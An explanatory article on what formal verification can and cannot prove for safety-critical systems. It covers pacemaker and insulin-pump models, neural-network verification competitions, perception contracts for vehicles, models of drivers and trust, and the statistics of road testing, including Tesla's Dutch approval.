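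The obvious remedy is a heart model that can behave in any way. A safety rule that holds for this model also holds for every real heart, because the model includes everything a real heart can do. However, *Towards the Emulation of the Cardiac Conduction System for Pacemaker Testing* (2016) points out that such models can also behave in ways no real heart does. This leads to false alarms, so engineers must confirm each problem on a more concrete model. Other results are ambiguous. With the most general model, the rapid pattern could mean either that the pacemaker's own pulses were coming back or that the atria were beating fast. Jiang and colleagues therefore built a series of heart models, from detailed tissue down to two independent sources of random beats. Whenever a counterexample was impossible or ambiguous, they moved to a more detailed model, making these judgements by hand from knowledge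 of physiology.

A more detailed heart model does not always help in checking a pacemaker. Researchers at Oxford modelled the heart's voltage as a continuous signal, which is closer to real tissue. Jiang and colleagues object that a pacemaker senses only the timing of beats, and that the extra complexity forced the Oxford group to use a less complete method of checking.

Manufacturers already had a way to break the loop. When the pacemaker detects a run of beats at the upper rate limit with a constant backward delay, it ignores atrial signals once for 500 ms. With this added to the model, the checker found no endless loop, and both rate limits still held. But the model only approximates the manufacturer's method. The real device compares each delay with an earlier one, but UPPAAL cannot store past clock values, so the team compared the delays with a fixed range instead.

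### A new feature that broke a proved rule

Another safeguard, the mode switch, did worse. In some patients the atria beat much too fast, but the natural relay between the chambers blocks many of these beats and keeps the ventricles at a tolerable rate. A dual-chamber pacemaker follows the atria, so it can carry the fast beats past the relay to the ventricles. The mode switch is meant to prevent this. It counts atrial intervals shorter than 350 ms and, when there are enough of them, makes the pacemaker stop following the atria.

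When Jiang and colleagues added this feature to the model they had already verified, the lower limit on heart rate no longer held. The pacemaker times each pulse from the last ventricular beat while it ignores the atria, and from the last atrial beat once it switches back. If an atrial beat triggers the switch back 990 ms after the last ventricular beat, the pacemaker waits another 150 ms, so the pulse comes at 1,140 ms. In the worst case the rate falls to about 52 beats a minute for one beat, which is a small lapse medically.

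The checker also found that the switch might never happen. For 50 ms after each ventricular beat, the pacemaker cannot register atrial beats. If the atria beat every 200 ms and one beat falls within this period, the pacemaker measures a single interval of 400 ms and counts it as slow. Enough of these slow intervals keep the counter from reaching its threshold.

Neither result shows that a pacemaker on sale has these faults. Jiang and colleagues worked from published descriptions, and they warn that the actual software, which they could not obtain, may behave differently. The favourable results are also weaker because the model may differ from the program.

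### The generic infusion pump

A public design avoids the problem of secret software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up the Generic Infusion Pump project with the University of Pennsylvania and a Fraunhofer research centre to produce safety models that any manufacturer can adapt. Manufacturers can use the University of Pennsylvania's *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)* to compare a design with the reference model before submitting it to a regulator.

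The project's main example is a pump that delivers a pain-relief drug, usually an opioid, at a steady rate. The patient can press a button for an extra dose, called a bolus. Too much of the drug can stop the patient's breathing. The researchers first identified what could go wrong, and *Generic Infusion Pump Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements Version 1.0* (2009) sets out the results. The pump has to handle a wrong drug or concentration, a dose outside the permitted range, an empty reservoir, a blocked line, and staff who pause an infusion and forget about it.

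Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011), in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, translated the reference model into UPPAAL by hand. Their version has more than 50 states and 100 transitions. They allowed users and hardware to produce any event at any moment, so the proofs hold whatever buttons people press. They then sorted the project's 97 safety requirements:

| Number | Outcome | Example |
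|---|---|---|
| 20 | Proved on the model | No bolus is possible during the self-test at start-up |
| 23 | Suitable for proof, but the model lacks the detail | The pump recalculates the remaining drug before each bolus |
| 31 | Left for checks on the finished pump | Each log entry carries a date and time |
| 23 | Too vague, or concerned with the pump's surroundings | Interruptions at low flow "should be minimal" |

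Kim and colleagues proved all 20 of the requirements they checked, about a fifth of the total, but only after adding time limits and alarm states that the reference model lacked. They do not conclude that the reference model was wrong, because a part they had not modelled, such as the user interface, might have been meant to raise those alarms.

Some proofs also establish less than the original wording of the requirements suggests. One requirement is that the pump raise an alarm when the calculated volume in the reservoir falls to a set level. The team did not model the component that calculates the volume, so they proved only that the alarm follows whenever that component reports a low volume. The proof would still hold if the calculation were wrong and the reservoir ran dry without an alarm.

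A tool then generated C code from the verified model, and the team wrote code by hand to connect it to a clock, the buttons and the hardware of a used pump. The proofs do not cover this connecting code, the operating system or the motor, so Kim and colleagues consider testing indispensable. In one test they paused an infusion, waited past the permitted time and confirmed that the alarm went off. Their model also does not include a patient, so the proofs do not cover the effect of a dose.

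### Glucose in the reading and glucose in the blood

An obvious safety rule for an insulin pump is to stop delivery when glucose falls below a threshold. *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) studies a simple controller that follows this rule. It chooses among five delivery rates and suspends insulin when the sensor reads 75 mg/dl (4.2 mmol/l) or less.

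Proving that the program obeys this rule would be easy, but the proof would cover only the sensor reading, not the patient's actual blood glucose. If the sensor reads 10 mg/dl too high, blood glucose of 66 appears as 76 and the pump need not suspend delivery, although anything below 70 counts as hypoglycaemia. Even with a perfect reading, glucose may keep falling long after the pump has stopped, because insulin acts most strongly about two hours after delivery and can go on acting for seven.

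A proof about blood glucose needs a model of the patient. Chen and colleagues used the Dalla Man model, ten equations for the movement of glucose and insulin through the body, which the FDA accepts as a substitute for animal trials. They assumed that the patient starts the night at 120 to 160 mg/dl, eats one meal with 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate and then nothing for 12 hours, and wears a sensor accurate to within 10 mg/dl. They aimed to verify that glucose never falls below 70 or rises above 300, and that it stays between 70 and 180 for the last two hours. They computed reachable sets through the controller's 144 decisions, as researchers do for pedestrians near a car. After they improved their software, each run finished within half an hour.

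The equations describe one published set of patient characteristics and omit exercise, prolonged fasting and the hormones that raise low glucose. Chen and colleagues also replaced the meal equations with fitted curves. They did not prove how far the two can differ, because the original equations only approximate laboratory measurements. The controller is a benchmark, and they do not propose it for clinical use. *A Data-Driven Approach to Artificial Pancreas Verification and Synthesis* (Kushner, Bortz and colleagues, 2018) addresses the dependence on fixed equations by inferring models from patients' own data and allowing a range of responses.

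The sensor assumption allows any pattern of errors up to 10 mg/dl, including patterns more erratic than real sensors produce, but a badly calibrated sensor can be wrong by far more. Chen and colleagues argue that no algorithm can do well with large errors, because it cannot in general distinguish a faulty reading from an accurate one. Some faults can be recognised, however. The device in *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control* has rules to detect lost signals and the falsely low readings that occur when someone lies on the sensor.

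That study used falsification, in which software searches a simulation for failures instead of trying to prove that there are none. The device forecasts glucose from past readings and stops the pump if the forecast is too low. An earlier prototype had already been through clinical trials. According to Chen and colleagues, the search found patterns of sensor error that made the forecast wrong and prevented the pump from stopping or restarting properly, but found none that made the device command excess insulin during hypoglycaemia. In a study of another controller, the search found violations of three of six properties. It found no violations of the other three, which concerned prolonged low or high glucose, but this does not prove that they always hold.

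*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) keeps the part that needs proof small. Its central dosing function has 25 lines of formally verified code, while the equivalent in OpenAPS, an open-source system, has 1,192. A neural network outside this function may propose any dose. The function calculates a cautious dose from current readings and limits how far the network can depart from it to three hours' worth of background insulin, which is the insulin a person needs without food. For someone who needs one unit an hour, the network could deliver at most three extra units in anticipation of a meal.

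If the meal never comes, the glucose that the body produces should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours. The proof of the code does not cover this physiological argument, and Venugopalan and colleagues accept that a wrong prediction might still cause low glucose. They aim to keep time in hypoglycaemia below 4 per cent, or just under an hour a day, which is a much weaker goal than preventing it entirely. The system also has a runtime monitor that compares the body's response with the expected one and treats a large discrepancy as a sign of serious failure. Seven people have used the system. The team assumes that nobody has tampered with the sensor or the pump hardware.

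### A proposal to add proof to the software standard

Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, published in September, want manufacturers to add proof to every stage of IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. (SaMD stands for "software as a medical device".) Several of them work for Assurea and Runtime Verification, firms with a commercial interest in verification, and two others come from the healthcare companies Fresenius Medical Care and Baxter. This is what they would add:

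| Stage | Proposed addition |
|---|---|
| Classification | More proof for software whose failure could do more harm |
| Planning | A list of properties to prove and a register of assumptions |
| Individual units of code | Proofs on the source code itself, alongside unit tests |
| Integration | Model checking of the design, with an argument that the model matches the code |
| Whole system | Checks of timing and behaviour against a model of the patient |
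| Release | A list of unproved properties and unmet assumptions |
| Later changes | New proofs wherever a change invalidates the old ones |
| Throughout | Runtime monitors for assumptions that nobody could prove |

Malhotra and colleagues overstate what formal verification can do. They write that it checks every possible failure mode and can ensure "a device that will never compromise a patient's life". They later contradict this by conceding that a proof covers only the properties someone wrote down, under the assumptions someone recorded, and only as far as any model matches the code. An engineer who had proved both of the pacemaker's rate limits would have had no warning of the endless loop, because neither limit forbids it.

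Their precedents come from other industries. Developers used mathematical proof instead of unit testing for the software that controls the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro, and they report no faults since the line opened in 1998. But engineers designed those trains and tracks, whereas the equations for a patient's glucose only approximate a natural process. Formal analysis also found five timing faults in the control software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe before launch, but a fault of the same kind still suspended the probe's operations in flight. The proposal gives no example of a medical device developed in the way it recommends.

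Parts of it still have good support. The pacemaker's mode switch shows why old proofs need checking after every change. Proofs on the source code would also remove one of the gaps in the pacemaker work, where the real program was unavailable. The list of unproved properties may be the most useful addition, because it shows the remaining uncertainty to the people who must decide whether to accept it. For the pain-relief pump, the list would have had 77 entries, each needing a more detailed model, a test, a design review or clearer wording.

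## The limits of proof for learned perception and human behaviour

The proofs about cruise control, pacemakers and pumps start from numbers such as a gap in metres, the time of a heartbeat or a glucose reading. A car with driver assistance estimates most of its numbers from camera images, using neural networks. It also relies on a driver whose attention no sensor measures directly. Researchers have extended proof to both the networks and the driver, but only by replacing what they do not know with a measured bound or a simplified model.

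### Why a pedestrian detector has no complete specification

A formal version of "detect every pedestrian" would need a rule that decides, for any possible image, whether it shows a pedestrian and where. Nobody can write that rule, because a pedestrian may be a child behind a parked van with only the shoes showing, or someone in a carnival costume, while a life-size poster of a person is not a pedestrian. If engineers had such a rule, they could run it in the car and would not need to train a detector.

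The available substitutes cover fewer cases. Labelled photographs give the right answer only for those photographs. A graphics program supplies the right answer for every image it generates, but it cannot draw everyone who appears on real streets.

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate the difficulty with a car approaching a stop sign. A theorem prover can show that a controller that always keeps enough braking distance never passes the sign, but the proof assumes the sign's position is known. No sensor reports that position, so software first has to find the sign in an image. Fulton and colleagues avoided this problem by using a video game, where, unlike on a street, each dangerous object has a known appearance. Their program found the objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures, then blocked moves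 that would break the safety rules.

They suggest partial requirements for real vision systems: objects should not vanish between frames, should move in physically possible ways, and should keep their identity when the light changes. A detector could meet all of these requirements and still never detect a particular pedestrian.

### What neural-network verifiers prove

Most verifiers for image networks check a more modest property called local robustness. A network is locally robust around an image it classifies correctly if its answer stays the same however each pixel is lightened or darkened by at most a small amount ε. There are far too many such variations to try one by one, so the verifier calculates with ranges of values instead of individual images.

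Suppose a network has one input *x*, the brightness of a single pixel, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron computes max(0, *x* − 0.5) and another computes max(0, 0.5 − *x*). The network subtracts both outputs from 0.15 and reports a pedestrian if the resulting score is positive. Each output lies between 0 and 0.1, so bounding them separately shows only that the score is at least 0.15 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.05, which is too low to prove that the network always reports a pedestrian. But at least one output is always zero. The verifier therefore splits the range at 0.5 and finds that the score is at least 0.05 in each half, so the network always reports a pedestrian. The best tools combine bounding and splitting in this way. In the worst case, each additional neuron doubles the number of pieces, which is why large networks are hard to verify.

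Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest in which programs try to prove or refute such properties within a time limit. These are some of the tasks closest to vehicles and robots, with the largest network for comparison:

| Task | Size | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | Ten safety properties over ranges of aircraft states |
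| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, images up to 64 × 64 pixels | The same sign after small changes to the pixels |
| Detecting objects | Cut-down version of the YOLO detector, images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still marks the same object |
| Recognising objects from an indoor robot's camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | The same object after tiny camera movements, for example a hundredth of a millimetre |
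| Classifying general photographs | 138 million parameters | The same class after changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

The winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. However, some of the teams that proposed problems had first shrunk their networks to make verification feasible. The aircraft task, which three programs solved completely, also differs from vision because its five inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can state what the network should do across a wide range of them.

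Carmakers seldom publish the size of their networks, so we can't compare parameter counts exactly, but input sizes allow a rough comparison. The cut-down detector receives about 8,000 numbers per image, while a single colour image from a two-megapixel camera contains about 6 million, and a car usually combines several cameras. Parameter count alone is also a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify, because it can be easier to verify a huge network when only one pixel varies than a small network when every pixel varies.

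Networks whose robustness is easier to prove are often less accurate. One team trained networks for provable robustness on small photographs of ten kinds of object. With changes of up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps, a typical network classified 84 per cent of the photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66 per cent. With changes of up to 8 steps, the network classified 57 per cent correctly, which is too few for use in a car, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35 per cent.

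Networks can also fail in many ways that don't involve small changes to pixels. One of the traffic-sign networks recognised 96 per cent of German signs but only 82 per cent of Chinese signs of the same types. Proofs about small changes to images of German signs would not have revealed this drop.

Another group of problems is closer to a claim about real roads. One network draws an image of a vehicle from five numbers that control the distance and the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to show that the estimate is about right for every image in a range. The best programs settled 20 of these 21 problems, 8 with proofs and 12 with counterexamples. The proofs cover only images that the first network can draw.

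The verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error. The second-place program, which an AI coding assistant wrote over two months, made none in the main track. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every program to output its proofs so that other software can check them.

### Perception contracts

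Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois studies how wrong the network's output can be and whether the rest of the system can tolerate that error, without analysing the network's internal workings. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, where the driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 below the limit.

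Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, set out the method:

1. The engineers choose a range of vehicle positions and surroundings, such as the direction and strength of the light.
2. For each true position, they define the set of estimates that the perception system may give. This is the perception contract. The real system conforms to it if its estimates always fall within the set under the chosen conditions.
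3. They prove that the controller keeps the vehicle safe even if every estimate is the worst one the contract allows.
4. If the system conforms and the proof succeeds, the whole vehicle is safe under those conditions.

In an invented lane-keeping example, a car has 0.8 metres of room on each side. At each step the controller moves the car back by half the offset that the camera reports, while wind and bumps can push it up to 0.1 metres further out. If the camera is wrong by at most *E* metres, a car that starts a step 0.8 metres off centre ends it at most 0.4 + *E*/2 + 0.1 metres off centre, so it stays in its lane if *E* is at most 0.6. If fog raises the error to 1 metre, the car could end up 1 metre off centre, outside its lane.

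Mitra's group first used contracts for a camera-based lane-keeping system on a straight road. They proved that the car stays in its lane whenever the camera's errors stay within the contract. Li and colleagues then used contracts for a drone that flies through a series of gates and for an aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2,300 metres from the runway on a 3-degree slope. The aircraft's perception system combines several neural networks with conventional image processing, and Li and colleagues considered it "well beyond the capabilities" of network verifiers.

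Their algorithm first tries to prove that the landing is safe under a wide range of conditions. If the proof fails, it narrows the conditions and tries again, until it finds either a proof or an example of an unsafe landing. It found conditions in which the landing is safe and others, such as a low sun, that could make it unsafe. Designers can use this result directly to decide when the system should refuse to operate. In early 2024 the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aeroplane, according to Quanta Magazine.

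The bound on the error comes from data. Li and colleagues sample positions and surroundings, run the perception system on each, and fit one curve to its typical output and another to the size of its errors. They choose the second curve so that a set share of the samples, such as 99 per cent, falls inside the bound. A standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, then limits how far the true share can lie below the measured one. To keep this gap under ε with confidence 1 − δ, they need

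*n* = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²)

samples. For 99.9 per cent confidence and a gap of one percentage point, *n* is about 34,500. For a tenth of a point, it is about 3.5 million. Strictly, the inequality applies to a bound that the engineers fixed beforehand, whereas the algorithm fits the bound to the same samples, so a careful user would check it on fresh ones.

The guarantee for the whole vehicle is therefore statistical, even though step 3 is a proof. If 99.9 per cent of a camera's estimates fall within the contract and the camera takes 10 images a second, one estimate will fall outside the contract every 100 seconds on average. A single bad estimate will seldom push a car out of its lane, but glare or fog can spoil many images in a row, and the proof does not cover what happens then. The samples must also resemble the conditions the car will meet, and engineers have to measure the network's errors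 again if they retrain it.

A contract cannot be used directly on the road, because it starts from the vehicle's true position, which the car does not know. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, reverse the contract. Their software takes the camera's estimate, works out which true situations could have produced it, and acts on the most dangerous of these. In simulation, the correction kept the car safe in 33 of 45 cruise-control situations in which the original system had been unsafe, and lengthened the corrected journeys by only 2.8 per cent on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to places where the bound, which another neural network had learned from data, was wrong. The correction therefore depends on a component with the same basic weakness as the one it corrects.

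### Models of drivers and users

A proof about shared control needs an explicit assumption about what the person might do. If the model allows any behaviour, the driver can always steer into a wall, so nothing useful can be proved. Restricting the model to sensible behaviour leaves out the lapses that make supervision dangerous.

*Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2019) uses a driver model from psychology, built in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought that includes limits such as fading memory and slow movement. The simulated driver steers and adjusts speed, then checks where other cars are, then decides whether to change lane, and repeats these tasks in the same order. The driver misjudges distances by a random amount and becomes more likely to overtake as the gap to the car ahead shrinks.

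The assistance system can advise this driver to change lane, stay or slow down, and can make small corrections to steering and speed. A number γ between 0 and 1 describes how readily the driver follows advice. If the driver would change lane with probability *p* without advice, advice to change lane raises the probability to γ + (1 − γ)*p*. With *p* = 0.3, a fairly compliant driver (γ = 0.6) changes lane with probability 0.72, and a stubborn one (γ = 0.2) with probability 0.44. Software searches for the combination of advice and corrections that makes a crash least likely.

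In one scenario, a car travelling at 25 metres per second comes up behind another that is 50 metres ahead and travelling at 15. Assistance reduced the modelled probability of a crash from 0.489 to 0.242. "Correct by construction" here means the best result available within the model, which is still a crash about one time in four. The calculation also assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed and that the driver's willingness to follow advice does not change, although false alarms can reduce it. Eiras and colleagues left comparison with real drivers to later work.

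Handing control back from a Level 3 system raises a different problem, because the driver is allowed to be doing something else when the request comes. The University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* describes a neural network that uses measurements of the driver's body and data from the car to predict how long the driver will need to take over. A conventional controller issues alerts based on this prediction. The York team studied how to combine verification of the network with verification of the controller.

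This approach replaces a fixed reaction time with an individual estimate, but it assumes that how soon someone can respond can be inferred from the measurements. If the network predicts three seconds for a driver who needs seven, the handover can fail even though both verifications succeed, because the network may give the same answer for all similar sensor readings and the controller may meet its specification. Only experiments with drivers can show how large such errors are.

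Users of assistive devices vary even more than drivers. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) argues that no model of a "typical" human exists, because people differ in age, background and ability. The same person may also be tired by evening, gain or lose strength over months, and grow less careful as a machine becomes familiar. If a proof assumes that a new wheelchair user is cautious, that assumption may be false six months later.

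Kress-Gazit and colleagues want designers to write down their assumptions about people's attention and response for each use, and to monitor them during operation so that the machine can switch to a safer mode when one fails. The specification itself is often unclear too. A rehabilitation robot has to stop a patient from falling but should otherwise stay out of the way, since too much help defeats the purpose of the exercise. Engineers can easily write a formula for preventing falls, but it is harder to write one for avoiding too much help, because that depends on what the patient could have managed alone that day.

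### Logics that express trust

Xiaowei Huang and Marta Kwiatkowska tried to make trust part of the specification by developing a logic for cognitive trust in stochastic multi-agent systems, which are groups of people or machines whose actions have partly random results. They treat trust as one agent's subjective judgement of another's ability to complete a task, which may lead the first to rely on the second. Their formulas can refer to beliefs, goals and intentions as well as to events. For example, a formula can express that a passenger will eventually trust a car, with at least a given probability, to complete a journey.

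A simplified, invented example shows how such a formula can be true or false. A driver does not know whether a lane-centring system is a good version, which handles a stretch of faded markings 99 per cent of the time, or a poor one, which handles it 60 per cent of the time. The driver at first considers the two equally likely, so the expected chance of success is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.60, or about 0.80. The formula "the driver trusts the system with probability at least 0.9" is false. After each success, the good version becomes more likely in the driver's mind:

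| Successful stretches | Belief that the system is good | Trust | Is trust at least 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | No |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.84 | No |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.89 | No |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | Yes |

A poor system will manage three stretches in a row about 22 per cent of the time (0.6³). The driver's trust will then be 0.92 in a system whose reliability is 0.60. A checker could calculate the probability of this kind of overtrust for a given design and show whether, for example, a warning before faded markings would reduce it.

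The calculation is only as reliable as its account of how people form beliefs. The driver in the example updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, which real drivers may not do. The method also has a mathematical limit, because no algorithm can decide every case in the full logic. Huang and Kwiatkowska therefore identified restricted versions that a computer can check. Kress-Gazit and colleagues still list trust among the open problems of specification. They add that a robot sharing control needs to estimate how far it can rely on the person, who may be too tired to do the task.

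### The dispute over provably safe cars

Some proposals for provably safe AI go much further than these results. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that mathematical proof is the only way to build very capable AI that people can control. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general framework with a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that model.

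A contributor to an online forum on AI safety later defended the approach with a narrower case, the self-driving car. The contributor proposed building a guarantee in layers. Programmers can already prove that the core of an operating system is free of certain faults, and engineers can measure how often sensors fail. The RSS rules define safe driving. A neural network may drive the car as long as simple, verified code blocks any action that breaks the rules. The contributor originally wrote that if everyone followed the rules, such a car would have an accident only when its sensors were wrong.

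Critics on the forum replied that RSS formalises far less than this. The road may be more slippery than the car estimates, the software may misread a junction even though every sensor works, and an obstruction may force the car off the marked road. They also objected that RSS contains little about pedestrians and assumes that they, too, behave reasonably.

The contributor answered that RSS does have rules for pedestrians. For example, a car must always be able to brake before it comes within 50 centimetres of one. The contributor defended the standard of not causing accidents on much the same grounds as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, but also revised the argument. The seminar contributor changed "have accidents" to "cause accidents", added exceptions for unlawful behaviour and freak events, and retitled the argument to say the proof depends on assumptions. The critics were therefore right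 about the original claim, but the revised one is much closer to what the RSS theorem supports.

They also disagreed about the code that blocks unsafe actions. One critic expected it either to restrict the car too much for it to drive well or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe. The contributor thought this too pessimistic, since many of the rules come down to limits on speed and distance. The online verification by Pek and colleagues supports the contributor, because their car took only safe paths even when its planner ignored all other traffic. But their method starts from a list of road users with bounded measurement errors. If the detector leaves a pedestrian off the list, the check will approve a path through that person.

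Sensor failure rates do not show whether learned perception is reliable, because a network can misread a sharp image from a working camera without any component having failed. One participant in the debate concluded that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the car would have to recognise everything it had never seen before. They suggested describing the goal as safety under explicit assumptions and measuring progress by how far researchers can weaken those assumptions.

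There has been some progress by that measure. Perception contracts replace the assumption that the car's perception is always correct with a bound on its errors in stated conditions, which researchers can test. Fulton and colleagues argue for continuing to use proof because purely statistical evidence requires an impractical amount of driving and must be collected again after even a slight change to the system. Contracts ease this problem only partly, because someone must still measure the detector's errors after it is retrained. If those errors stay within the old bound, the proof about the controller still holds.

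The same approach suits an insulin pump better than a car. Like the gate proposed for cars, the dosing code in GlucOS limits what a neural network can do, but its limit can be set in units of insulin, and the code does not have to recognise unfamiliar objects.

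## What road tests, simulations and virtual patients can show

A perception contract is only as reliable as the images engineers used to measure the camera's errors. Road tests and patient trials also depend on samples, which often include no deaths or serious injuries, the events that matter most. A record without such events is evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence if the record is short.

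### The limit that a clean record sets

Suppose that each kilometre carries the same small probability λ of a fatal crash, and that what happens in one kilometre does not affect the next. The probability of driving *n* kilometres without a fatal crash is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for small λ is very close to exp(−λ*n*). To find the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time, set

exp(−λ*n*) = 0.05, which gives λ*n* = ln 20 ≈ 3, or λ ≈ 3/*n*.

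At any higher rate, a clean record would be even less likely, so testers rule out those rates at 95 per cent confidence. The same calculation works for patients, nights or bites of food, and it gave the limit of 1 in 670 for the feeding robot's 2,000 feedings. The result is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American traffic killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

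This distance is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If deaths do occur, testers have to estimate the rate from their number, and small numbers vary a lot by chance. An estimate accurate to within 20 per cent takes about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, however long those take to accumulate. The same formulas give much shorter distances for more common events:

| Event | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show a rate no higher | Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% |
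|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Engineers could learn a good deal about a car's crash rate from a few million miles of driving, but much less about its death rate unless they know how the two are related for that system. A car that avoids many scrapes in car parks but occasionally fails to detect a lorry at high speed could have a low crash rate and a high death rate. As cars improve, crashes and deaths become rarer, so more miles are needed to measure how often they happen.

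Testers can shorten the distance by accepting a lower confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes use 50 per cent for vehicle components. At that level, the required distance would fall from 275 million miles to 64 million, but a car with exactly the average American death rate would have an even chance of passing.

All of these figures assume that the system and its use stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), regards this assumption as the basis of RAND's argument. He accepts RAND's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without accident. But carmakers change their software every few weeks or months. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the version of the software the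 claim is about. By this strict standard, distance driven before an update does not count as evidence for the updated software.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, tried to account for software updates by modelling how reliability changes over time. They used 51 months of data from Waymo's test cars on when human drivers took over. Such models can use miles driven before an update, but they assume that the trend in reliability continues, and an update that introduces a new fault can break that trend.

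Failures are also not always independent. Thousands of cars with identical software share the same faults, so a blinding low sun on one evening may affect many of them at once. A fault that appears only on snow will not show up in summer driving, however many kilometres the cars cover.

### Twenty-four million kilometres in the Netherlands

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, in April 2026. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published that June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had since driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". On 30 November, San Vicente (2026) reported in *« Pas d'incidents pertinents »* that there had still been no relevant incident that required the authority to act.

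RDW's explanation does not define "relevant". CNA's *Dutch road authority says 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands using 'self-driving' software* paraphrased the word as "serious". If RDW meant at least that nobody had died, the upper limit on the death rate is 3 divided by 24 million kilometres, or 125 deaths per billion kilometres.

In 2024, 675 people died on Dutch roads, according to Statistics Netherlands' *More road traffic deaths in 2025*. Motor vehicles, excluding motorcycles and mopeds, covered 137.5 billion kilometres that year, a provisional figure from Statistics Netherlands' *Traffic performance motor vehicles; kilometres, type of vehicle, territory*. That is about 4.9 deaths per billion kilometres, near the middle of the range of 1.9 (Norway) to 7.8 (Czechia and the United States) in ITF's *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* (2025).

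Driving 24 million kilometres without a death therefore does not rule out a death rate 25 times the Dutch average. At the average rate, that distance would produce only 0.12 deaths, so a fleet of ordinary cars would have an 89 per cent chance of causing none. Even a fleet five times as dangerous would have a chance of about 55 per cent. To show a rate no higher than the average of 5 deaths per billion kilometres, the cars would need to drive 600 million kilometres without a death. At the average pace of the first ten weeks, that would take about four and a half years.

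The figure of 4.9 is also not quite the right benchmark, because it includes cyclists who fell without anyone else being involved. They made up nearly a third of cyclist deaths between 2021 and 2025. Counting only the 220 people who died in passenger cars gives 2.0 deaths per billion car-kilometres, but leaves out anyone a car ran over. A fair comparison would count everybody killed in crashes involving cars of similar age on similar roads.

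Collisions are more common, so they are more informative. Tesla's own Dutch figures, in AutoWeek's *Zelfrijdende Tesla's in Nederland 3,5 keer minder vaak*, cover 23.6 million kilometres with the system on:

| Road | Collisions with the system on | Collisions with the system off | Collisions expected with the system on, at the rate with it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0 in 16.6 million km | 33 in 158.7 million km | 3.5 |
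| Other roads | 3 in 7.0 million km | 109 in 152.9 million km | 5.0 |

If these figures cover the same driving as RDW's, a collision did not automatically count as a relevant incident. If the system made no difference, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance of seeing no collisions on motorways, so that record is fairly good evidence of fewer collisions. On other roads, there would be about a 27 per cent chance of seeing three or fewer, so the difference could easily be luck. Tesla claims 3.4 times fewer collisions on motorways but does not explain the figure. Counting one collision instead of none gives roughly the same result.

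Even the motorway difference may not come from the system, because drivers choose when to switch it on. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for regulators, acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If people take over in heavy rain or at roadworks, crashes there count against manual driving. The record also measures the car and driver together, so a kilometre counts as safe even if the driver had to grab the wheel to prevent the system from crashing.

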